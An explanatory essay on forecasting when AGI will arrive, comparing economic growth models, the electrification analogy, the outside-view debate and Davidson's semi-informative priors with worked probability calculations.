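This arithmetic does not involve AI, which Hanson introduced by asking what could speed up the whole economy at once. Better farming or mining would not, because each is a small share of a rich country's output, whereas wages account for about two thirds of income. Machines that replaced human workers would affect nearly everything, and people could build them much faster than they can raise and educate a child. In 2008 Hanson guessed that such machines would be copies of scanned human brains. He thought other routes to AGI were unlikely to succeed soon, but today's leading AI companies took one of them.

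### A curve that reaches infinity

David Roodman, an economist then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and a term for wear and tear, his equation is

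growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is gross world product and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and the economy grows exponentially. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's estimate of B is 0.55.

A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date. Suppose an economy takes 20 years to double, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 20 years, 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 40 years, so the economy doubles infinitely many times within 40 years. In exponential growth every doubling would take 20 years, and the economy would never reach infinite size.

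With B at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the last. Roodman's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. On the simple curve, the doublings from 2019 would run like this:

| Doubling | Length | Complete by |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.9 years | 2028 |
| Second | 6.1 years | 2034 |
| Third | 4.1 years | 2038 |
| Fourth | 2.8 years | 2041 |
| Fifth | 1.9 years | 2043 |
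| All the rest | 4.2 years | 2047 |

World output has grown around 3% a year since 2019. At that pace, the first doubling will finish in the early 2040s, not in 2028.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, explains why an economy's growth rate might depend on its size. Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it doubles its workers, machines and skills, which doubles output. If it also doubles its technology, those inputs become twice as productive, and output rises to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it adds 4 units of each input, including technology, instead of 1. Each input triples from 2 units to 6, and output grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, from 4 to 36, compared with a factor of 4 in the first generation. Technology allows growth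 to speed up in this way because everyone can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a drill.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite, because new ideas take time to spread and natural resources run out. When he added resources that the economy could deplete, his simulated boom ended in a collapse. He takes the infinite output in his model as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable in both directions, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

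Earlier projections of this kind give reason to take such dates lightly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Hanson also fitted such a curve to world output for comparison, and it reached infinity in 2004.

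### How good is the evidence?

Two transitions are a very small sample, with only two speed-ups to average and one complete interval between transitions, the farming era. The foraging era has no clear beginning, so its length depends on where a historian starts counting. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admits that the data on the animal, foraging and early farming eras are "pretty poor". He defends the model on the grounds that it makes a bold prediction people can check, which is that within a century or so, growth will change in under five years to a mode in which the economy doubles every month or faster. That makes it a respectable hypothesis, but someone deciding what to expect before 2050 has to do so without knowing the result.

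Roodman's curve depends on growth having accelerated fairly smoothly, but Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence that it did before the modern era. Much of the early data is close to guesswork. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE in a classic study by the economist Michael Kremer come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel fitted a version of the growth equation to population estimates up to 1700, the plausible values of B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data were also consistent with a steady growth rate (B = 0).

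Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that the Industrial Revolution was a one-off change. Farming societies depended on plants and muscles for energy, and had little schooling and almost no organised research. He cites the historian Robert Allen's account, in which trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap, so inventing labour-saving machines was profitable. If growth rose because a country overcame particular obstacles, we have no reason to expect it to rise again.

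In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the criticism of the data. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration between antiquity and 1500. But bad data can't show that growth was steady either, and Christiano thought continuous acceleration was the simpler hypothesis. He added that a sudden change is harder to explain if it had many causes, unless they all changed together. Garfinkel answered that they did roughly change together, over a few centuries, and that some of them helped cause others.

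Roodman objected in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B is 1, when any value above zero leads to infinity. He also argued that a history of sudden jumps is no more reassuring than a smooth curve, because Hanson's version leads to even faster growth. But he put significant weight on the possibility that all of the jumps are in the past. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was much higher than his own model predicted from earlier data, and output since 1990 was lower. The post *Hyperbolic growth* shows the same slowdown in doubling times. After the year 0, world output took 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still.

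The slowdown has a good explanation, which weakens the curve as a way to date AGI. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), points to the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as countries get richer. For most of history, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Once richer families began having fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people, and growth in the leading economies settled at a steady rate. AGI could restart the loop, because companies could spend extra output on more computers to produce ideas. Davidson judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

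If this is right, growth stopped accelerating because the world ran short of new minds, and AGI would make it accelerate again. The date of the acceleration then depends on the date of AGI, so using Roodman's 2047 to forecast AGI would be circular.

The surviving claim is only that growth has sped up enormously at least once. Christiano's view on whether it will happen again soon was "maybe, maybe not", which he said is still a big change for someone who had assumed the future must resemble the last hundred years.

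### Forty years of electric motors

Electricity is the usual comparison for people who expect AI to change the economy slowly. The economic historian Paul David described its spread in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, when electric motors supplied just over half of that power.

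David's explanation is the design of the factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners packed the machines close to the shafts in buildings several storeys high. Many who switched to electricity at first only replaced the steam engine with a big motor, which saved some fuel. The large gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But few would tear down a working factory to do this, so most waited until the old one wore out.

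In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) apply the same reasoning to AI. They argue that its effects will depend on how quickly people and institutions adapt, as with earlier general-purpose technologies, and they expect this adaptation to take decades. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Large language models are an invention, and a product that uses one, such as a code editor, is an innovation. Diffusion begins when a few individuals use the product to build simple apps, and continues as people adapt their habits and organisations to it. He stresses the "big gap" between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

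They have kept to this view. A companion guide followed in September 2025, and Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) advertised a public conversation in January where Kapoor would present the argument again.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that its opponents move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI belongs with past technologies". The criticism is fair, because AI could share electricity's slow adoption and still differ from it in nearly every other way. AGI, by definition, could plan a better factory as well as a person could, which no electric motor could do. But planning was only part of the delay. Someone still had to pay for the new building, and AGI would not by itself make owners willing to scrap an old one.

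### Arrival and spread

A technology arrives when someone can make it work, and it spreads when people reorganise their lives and businesses around it. AI timelines are forecasts of arrival. The comparisons from economic history mostly concern spread:

| Comparison | What it forecasts | What it implies about the arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's growth modes | When world growth speeds up, and by how much | AGI comes before the speed-up, if AGI causes it |
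| Roodman's curve | When output would grow without limit | The same |
| David's electric factories | How long a working technology takes to raise productivity | Nothing |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology | How long AI takes to change the economy | Nothing directly |

Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is weak evidence that AGI is far away. An observer in 1900 who looked only at factory productivity might similarly have concluded that electric motors did not work. David's findings are compatible with expecting AGI in 2028 and large economic effects in the 2060s.

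Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is useful to forecast the arrival of AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025, they argue that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. Even if that is true of the economy, when AGI will exist is still a factual question, and the answer matters to anyone worried about what AGI might do before most firms have adopted it.

The growth comparisons imply that AGI would spread faster than electricity did. Hanson noted that each past transition took less time than one doubling of the old economy, which today would mean less than 15 to 20 years. Electricity took about 40. If growth is to explode on Roodman's date of 2047, and AGI needs David's 40 years to transform the economy, it should have arrived in 2007, so at least one of the two comparisons must be wrong about AI. The slower AGI spreads, the earlier it has to arrive for growth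 to speed up by a given date, so a person who believes in both slow diffusion and Hanson's dates should expect AGI very soon.

### Reference class tennis

Hanson's use of farming and industry led to a long argument with Yudkowsky about whether anyone can take an outside view of AGI. The argument had begun by 2005 on a futurist mailing list. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, claimed that no past situation is similar enough to permit an outside view, and that people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what it should prove. Hanson replied that forecasters can do statistics on any set of cases, and that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky asked why he should use that class rather than, say, predictions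 by people whose names end in N.

In June 2008 Hanson made the case from growth modes in *Outside View of Singularity*. Yudkowsky replied in *The Outside View's Domain* with a parody based on an argument of Plato's. Plato argued that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, and that death is the opposite of life as sleep is of waking, so the living must come from the dead and our souls must exist in Hades. Death does resemble sleep, but the resemblance does not make people wake up from death. Yudkowsky's general point was that a shared feature supports a prediction only if the underlying causes are also the same.

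Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called this problem "reference class tennis". One blogger had classed belief in a coming "singularity", a sudden transformation brought about by AI, with other beliefs that a new world is coming, which had supposedly never been right. Hanson classed the event itself with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would choose the origins of life and human intelligence, and conclude that people who expect business as usual will look foolish. Anyone can respond to one class by proposing another, and only the outcome will show which was apt.

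He also explained why the outside view works so well in the experiments that made it famous. Students who planned to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished it one day before, and when asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before. The outside view works there because the new essay resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. Farming, industry and AGI differ from one another far more than essays do, so the method's success with essays is little reason to trust it for forecasting AGI.

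Hanson objected in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his replies had gone well beyond projecting the next jump from growth statistics. He described the inside and outside views as ends of a continuum. Both sides rely on abstractions, he argued, and the question is which ones have a good record. He said his own came from the study of economic growth, where many researchers had used and tested them, while Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improvement", which few people had used to predict anything.

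Yudkowsky is right about the choice of reference class, since two or three economic transitions can't settle whether AGI belongs with them. But his argument doesn't show that the inside view is any better. In 2010 he expected a single AI to improve itself very rapidly and leave the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected copied brains. So far, several companies have made steady gains by training larger neural networks, which neither man predicted. Yudkowsky also gave no date. He said he preferred "weak, vague predictions" drawn from causes, and he predicted only that some AI would eventually improve itself in this way.

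Hanson's crude outside view is still evidence against treating the past century's growth rates as fixed, as inside-view forecasts tend to do. It supports the claim that the economy's growth rate can change, but gives much less support to a particular date for such a change, and his own calculations of that date differ by two centuries.

### Kokotajlo's proposal

"Outside view" originally meant reference class forecasting, the method Flyvbjerg used on railways, but people began to apply it to analogies, extrapolated trends, deference to experts, corrections for bias and even a general suspicion of strange-sounding ideas. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) recommends that people drop the phrase and say which of these they mean.

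Kokotajlo opens by disputing the claim that people must rely on the outside view to understand AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He calls this exactly backwards, since the outside view would be much more useful if there had been many earlier cases.

The loose use of "outside view" matters because reference class forecasting has done well in studies of planning and prediction, and other methods seem to share that support when they go by the same name. Someone who compares AI with electricity and calls it "taking the outside view" seems to have decades of psychology research supporting the comparison, but the experiments never tested comparisons of that kind. Some readers thought banning the term went too far, since the contrast between looking at a case and looking at similar cases still helps them think. They could keep the contrast and still accept Kokotajlo's main point, that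 evidence for one method is not evidence for all of them.

Under his more specific terms, Roodman's curve is a trend extrapolation, and David's factories, when applied to AI, are an analogy. Hanson's growth modes are a reference class with two or three members, plus an extrapolation from one to the next. Roodman remarked that his curve and Hanson's modes are both "arguably" outside views, although they describe the same history in incompatible ways. Calling both outside views does not help a forecaster choose between them.

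## Davidson's 2021 report: four reference classes combined into one probability

Forecasters can avoid choosing a single reference class by weighing several against each other. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) is the most developed attempt to do this for AGI. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and had since received only annual updates on how many people work on AI, how much computing they use, and whether AGI exists yet. He concluded that in 2021 this person should have given AGI about an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and 20% by 2100.

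These figures are priors, or starting points for someone who has not yet looked at what AI systems can do. Davidson calls them "semi-informative" because, unlike the older rule he started from, they use some general knowledge about how research goes.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. In full, his rule of succession is:

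chance that the next trial succeeds = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

After three sunrises in three days, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise the next day, whereas the raw frequency would give 1. The rule adds 1 to the successes and 2 to the trials, which has the same effect as imagining two earlier trials, one a success and one a failure. Davidson's web summary misprints the denominator as trials + 1 in one place, but its worked examples correctly use trials + 2.

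Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before any trials all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. Each failure makes high values of p less plausible. After N failures, the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − p)ᴺ, and the average value of p is 1/(N + 2).

To apply this to AGI, treat each year of research as a trial. There were 64 failures between the end of 1956 and the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is

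65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The same rule gives implausibly high probabilities when there are no trials on record. It implies that the people at Dartmouth should have assigned a 50% probability to AGI by 1957 and a 91% probability to AGI within ten years. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

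Davidson argues that this early optimism also inflates the 20%. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is the record of failure. But in 1956, anyone who knew a little about research also had reason to doubt it because very ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year.

He makes the same complaint about the common inference that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has, as in the joke about fusion. A building finished a month ago will probably stand for much longer than another month, because most buildings stand for decades. The inference is roughly right only when something has already lasted much longer than people first expected.

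### The first-trial probability

Davidson's repair is to replace the 2 in Laplace's formula with a number m that reflects how hard the goal looked at the outset. After N failures,

chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + m)

Before any trials the chance is 1/m, which he calls the first-trial probability. If m is 100, the chance of AGI in 1957 was 1%, and after 64 failures it was 1/164. The chances of failure over several years cancel in the same way as before, so the chance of at least one success in the next n trials is

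n ÷ (N + m + n − 1)

For the 16 years to 2036, this gives 16/179, or 8.9%. The formula also implies that, before research starts, there is an even chance of success within m − 1 trials. The unit of time no longer matters, provided the forecaster picks m to match it. For example, someone who thinks a field has a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years can choose a yearly or a monthly m that gives that figure.

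A forecaster also has to decide how much failures should lower the estimate. In the general version, the chance after N failures is 1/(m + N/v), where 1/m is the original estimate and v is the number of imaginary successes before the start. A larger v means more confidence in the original estimate. Starting from 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers the yearly chance to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1, 1 in 200 if v is 1, and 1 in 110 if v is 10. Davidson thought the drop was much too large when v was 0.1 and much too small when it was 10, and he mostly used 1.

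The starting date hardly matters here unless m is small, although it matters a lot to the one-generation argument. With m at 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2% counting from 1956 and 4.8% counting from 2000. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, gives 0.2%, but that treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted the years by how much technology improved in them, the figure rose to 3.1%.

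### Four reference classes

The most important number is therefore m, which is also the hardest to choose. Davidson estimated it from four reference classes, which he says he picked because he could get a usable number from each, not because they were the most relevant to AGI.

He gave the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is trying to build. AGI fits this description fairly well, since well-funded laboratories are working towards it and most experts think it possible in principle. To show what such fields can do, Davidson listed some fast advances:

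| Starting point | Achievement | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1945: atomic bomb | 15 |
| 1930: strong nuclear force unknown | 1951: first nuclear power plant | 21 |
| 1927: DNA's role in heredity unknown | 1957: link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
| 1900: only primitive treatments for infection | 1962: most of today's antibiotic classes on the market | 62 |
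| 1900: no sustained, controlled aeroplane flight | 1969: Moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |

This is the one-generation argument with dates added, and he concedes that "there is clearly a selection bias in this list". Some of the endpoints are also generous. For example, the 1951 power plant was an experimental reactor in Idaho that at first lit four light bulbs.

The full report draws on 11 such successes, and their median completion time is 75 years. This is evidence against the strong form of the one-generation argument. Even among fields picked because they succeeded, the typical one took longer than the predicted 25 to 50 years.

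Davidson did not try to calculate a base rate from these successes. Instead he asked which probabilities would be unreasonable given that fields sometimes do this well. He thought a field like AI deserved at least a 5% chance of success in its first 50 years:

50 ÷ (m + 49) = 5%, so m = 951

He rounded this to a minimum first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000. He also didn't want to go above a 50% chance in 50 years, or about 1 in 50 for the first trial. A more cautious estimate, which tries to correct for selection bias, falls between these limits at a 25% chance within 100 years, or 1 in 300. All of these percentages are judgements.

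Technologies that transformed work and society are much rarer. Davidson counts two, the farming and industrial revolutions, which Hanson also used. Two in 10,000 years gives an annual chance of 1 in 5,000, which would make AGI very unlikely in any given decade. But he assumes such a change is more likely in years when technology improves more, which puts the chance in 1957 between 1 in 40 and 1 in 130. AGI is only one of the technologies that could transform society, so its chance should be no higher. He settles on a ceiling of about 1 in 100.

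The assumption about technological progress has the largest effect on this estimate, since it multiplies the raw frequency by between 38 and 125. The assumption is reasonable, but two cases are too few to test it. Davidson gave this class some weight.

As a check on the whole approach, Davidson considered other exciting technologies that scientists are now trying to build. If AGI gets a decent probability because a serious field is pursuing it, other ambitious goals should get one too, and together they might imply an absurd number of revolutions per decade. He supposed that scientists in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies, with fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive within ten years, which gives each a chance of less than 1 in 200 per year. A technology that started at 1 in 100 would be down to 1 in 200 after a century of failure, so he took 1 in 100 as the ceiling. He gave this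 little weight because both the ten and the 0.5 are rough guesses.

Mathematical conjectures are relevant if AGI depends on a deep insight, such as a new algorithm. AI Impacts had studied how long notable conjectures take to resolve and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. At that rate, half of all conjectures would remain open after about 118 years. Davidson considered these data the best of the four reference classes but gave this class the least weight, because he doubted that building AGI is much like proving a theorem.

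| Reference class | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals of a serious field | at least 1% | at least 7% | most |
| Transformative technologies | at most 9% | at most 33% | some |
| Other exciting technologies | at most 9% | at most 33% | little |
| Mathematical conjectures | 6% | 25% | least |

Davidson combined these rows by judgment, not by a formula. He chose a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 for the first-trial probability, with 1 in 300 as his best guess, and added that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. At 1 in 300, a new field has an 8% chance of reaching its goal within 25 years and a 14% chance within 50. So his reading of history supports the weak conclusion of the one-generation argument, that nobody can rule out success within a lifetime, but it gives no reason to expect success in that time.

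Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the method in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) and considers the choice of reference classes one of the most important parts of the framework. The explanation mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 when m is 300. Reviewers of Davidson's report proposed other classes, including hard business problems, the time from a technology's conception to its realisation (for computers, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing), and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. A forecaster who gave most weight to the ancient ambitions would get a far lower probability. Using four classes divides the reference class problem into several judgements, each easier to inspect, but doesn't remove it.

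### Counting researchers and computation

The calculation so far counts each year as one trial, whether a handful of people work on AI, as in 1956, or tens of thousands do. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial by research effort and by computation.

For research effort he borrowed a standard model from economics:

rate of improvement = δ × L × Aᵠ

Here A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if past progress makes further progress easier and negative if past progress makes it harder. As long as φ is below 1, which the history of research supports, A grows as a power of the total research done so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of total research, so a 1% increase in total research improves the technology by about 2% at any stage of the field. Davidson assumed that each 1% improvement in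 the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Each 1% increase in total research therefore also has the same chance of producing AGI as any other 1% increase.

Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so he let 4% growth count as one trial. His preferred source had AI growing at 11%, which makes 2.75 trials a year. That gives 176 failures by 2020 and 44 more trials by 2036:

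44 ÷ (176 + 300 + 43) = 8.5%

His own, more exact calculation gives 8%, about twice the calendar-year figure.

Davidson measured computation by the largest amount anyone had used to develop a single AI system. He assumed that 1% more research is equivalent to about 5% more computation. He based this on OpenAI's finding that the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings, while total research roughly doubled. One trial is then a 20% increase in computation.

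There were about 220 such increases between the computation a dollar bought in 1956 and the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. There would be about 55 more if computation became 100 times cheaper by 2036 and the largest training run then cost $1 billion. With m at 300, the probability of AGI by 2036 is 9.5%.

Davidson also tried biological anchors like Cotra's. One version gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain does in its first 30 years, which he put at 10²⁴ operations. Another gives it 50% by the time a run uses as much as all of evolution, or 10⁴¹. The evolution anchor produced the higher probability for 2036, 17% against 12%, even though it requires far more computation. AI developers had nearly reached the brain's lifetime total by 2020 without producing AGI, which counts heavily against the lifetime anchor. The evolution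 version starts counting failures only at 10²¹ operations, which developers had passed very recently, so few failures counted against it. Averaging these with his other computation estimates gave 15%.

### Eight per cent

To combine the calendar, research and computation versions, Davidson gave each an initial weight, then adjusted the weights according to how probable each version had made the absence of AGI up to 2020. Suppose two versions started with equal weight, and one implied an 80% chance of AGI by 2020 and the other 1%. The first implied a 20% chance of no AGI by then and the second 99%, so their weights become 17% and 83%.

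He also set aside some weight for the possibility that AGI can never be built. This has a strange effect on optimists. Take someone who starts with 20% on "impossible" and the rest on the calendar version:

| First-trial probability | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 94% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 5.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21% | 1.2% |

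Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy should now think it is probably impossible, because it still has not been built, while someone who expected it to take about a century has much less reason to change their mind. Davidson took this as another reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1 in 20.

His final estimates come from three sets of inputs:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
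| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Most of the counts in the high estimate also start around 2000, so they leave out the earlier decades of failure. Davidson set the weights by intuition and published a tool that lets readers enter their own.

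He concluded that seventy or so years without AGI is good evidence against the view that it would be easy, but can't by itself justify a very low probability for the next decade or two. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the details above. To get down to even 0.1% for AGI before 2033, the upper limit of Bouchard's estimate, a forecaster using the calendar version in 2025 would have needed a first-trial probability of about 1 in 7,000, which amounts to expecting in 1956 that AGI would take around 7,000 years.

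### The same calculation at the end of 2026

If December 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar version will have 70 failures and ten trials left before the end of 2036. For m = 300 the chance is

10 ÷ (70 + 300 + 9) = 10/379 = 2.6%

| First-trial probability | By 2036, as of end of 2020 | By 2036, as of end of 2026 | By 2100, as of end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 30% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 17% |
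| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 6.5% |

The probability of AGI by 2036 has therefore fallen by more than a third during the fastest six years of progress in the history of AI, mainly because ten years remain instead of sixteen. Six more years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370.

The probability can't rise, because the calculation uses only one fact about AI, which is that AGI has not arrived. A year in which models go from failing most FrontierMath problems to solving nearly all of them counts as one failure, just as 1974 does, when governments were cutting AI funding.

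Davidson knowingly left out what many people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought including it would lower the near-term figures, since the systems of that time were clearly far from AGI. Assuming no AGI before the end of 2025 cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. As of 2026, much of the omitted evidence would raise the near-term figures.

A forecaster can still use the prior to work out how strong that evidence has to be. Moving from 2.6% to an even chance of AGI by 2036 requires evidence about 37 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The ratio is 17 when starting from 5.6% and 107 when starting from 0.9%. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computation now have central estimates in the 2030s. Anyone who accepts both Davidson's prior and a forecast like that is treating the recent record of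 AI as evidence of roughly this strength. Evidence that strong is hard to get from a few benchmark scores, but much easier to get from years of steady gains across many kinds of work.

The computation version does depend on something that has changed, the cost of the largest training run. Davidson's central assumption, that this would reach $1 billion only in 2036, was far too low. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Davidson's assumptions imply that computation would grow 1.9-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten used a rate of 3.6-fold to check Cotra's forecast, and at that rate AI developers would reach Davidson's 2036 level in 2028.

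Growth of 3.6-fold a year adds about 42 trials between 2020 and the end of 2026, for a total of 265 failures. Suppose the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion, which was Davidson's aggressive assumption. Then about 38 trials remain, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

38 ÷ (265 + 300 + 37) = 6.3%

This is more than twice the calendar figure, but lower than the 9.5% that the same method gave as of 2020. Faster growth in computation raises the probability by adding future trials, but lowers it because developers have already run more trials without producing AGI. Another decade of 3.6-fold growth would raise the figure to 11%, but at his projected prices the last training run would cost about $37 trillion.

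### A base rate that broke

The best-documented of the four base rates, the one for solving open mathematics problems, no longer holds. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that mathematics papers mention most often. During a wave of AI results, 32 of them were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. That is roughly a hundred times the 0.3 or so expected at AI Impacts' rate of 1 in 170 a year.

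The old rate had fitted the previous decades quite well. It described how fast human mathematicians solved problems, and it stopped being accurate when they were no longer the only ones solving them. A forecaster who looked only at when past conjectures were resolved would not have seen the change coming.

It would be a mistake to put the new rate into Davidson's formula as another fact about how long deep insights take. If AGI needs a new algorithm, and AI systems can now find proofs that eluded people for decades, they may well find the algorithm sooner. This is a serious argument for shorter timelines, but it takes the inside view, reasoning from what these systems can do. Its strength depends on whether AI research resembles mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

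### What the reviewers said

Hájek and the philosopher Jeremy Strasser reviewed Davidson's report. They objected that his final probability, which they quoted as 7.3%, was too precise for such vague inputs. Davidson agrees that only the first significant figure is meaningful, and his headline figure is 8%. Even with rounding, his high estimate is still 18 times his low one.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a probability of one half, although people know much more about the first. Davidson's method can represent this difference through the number of imaginary successes. After ten tails in a row, the estimate for the fair coin is still one half, while Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads for the unknown coin at 1 in 12. However, the method still produces a single number,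 and two people who both say 8% could differ greatly in how readily they would change it.

In his reply to Hájek and Strasser, Davidson discusses a more basic objection, that AI research is nothing like a series of lottery draws with a constant chance of winning. AGI probably requires several advances that build on one another, so it was much less likely in 1957 than in 1990. He tested this with a model in which AGI needs several separate parts, keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25%. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with 100, because some of the probability shifted from the early years to later ones.

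This reply works only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many parts are still missing. Suppose three independent parts are missing, and each has resisted 64 years of effort. Even under Laplace's rule, which tends to give high probabilities, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Someone who can name the missing parts and show that they are independent therefore has a good argument for a low probability. But naming them requires inside-view reasoning, and the argument fails if the next few years of AI progress show that the list is wrong.

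Hanson, who also reviewed the report, had long favoured forecasting from researchers' estimates of past progress, which the report excludes. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability over 20 years. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way, which at a constant pace implies a wait of two to four centuries. Davidson avoided such estimates because he doubted that anyone could judge what fraction of the work was done. The speed of progress since then suggests that he was right, at least about the answers Hanson collected.

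Davidson also considered whether his method would give a non-negligible probability to absurd events, such as alchemists finding the philosopher's stone. He thought it would not, because the inputs would reflect that people have tried for many centuries, that hardly anyone is trying now, and that there is good reason to think it impossible. He was less confident that the method can distinguish between similar goals. A slightly easier definition of AGI would belong to the same four classes and would probably get the same 1 in 300. Forecasts for different versions of AGI can differ by decades, so a prior that doesn't distinguish between them can't be very precise about any of them.

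The most direct way to judge the method would be to test it on the past. Davidson suggested taking a list of things people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, calculating a probability for each, and checking whether the probabilities matched what happened, but he left this for future research.

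## Scoring old technology forecasts

Davidson wanted to test his method on what people in 1920 expected of the twentieth century. Researchers have run simpler tests of this kind by collecting old predictions and counting how many came true. The success rates range from under 10% to over 80%, sometimes for the same forecaster. Much of that spread comes from differences in which predictions the scorers included and what they counted as correct.

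### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

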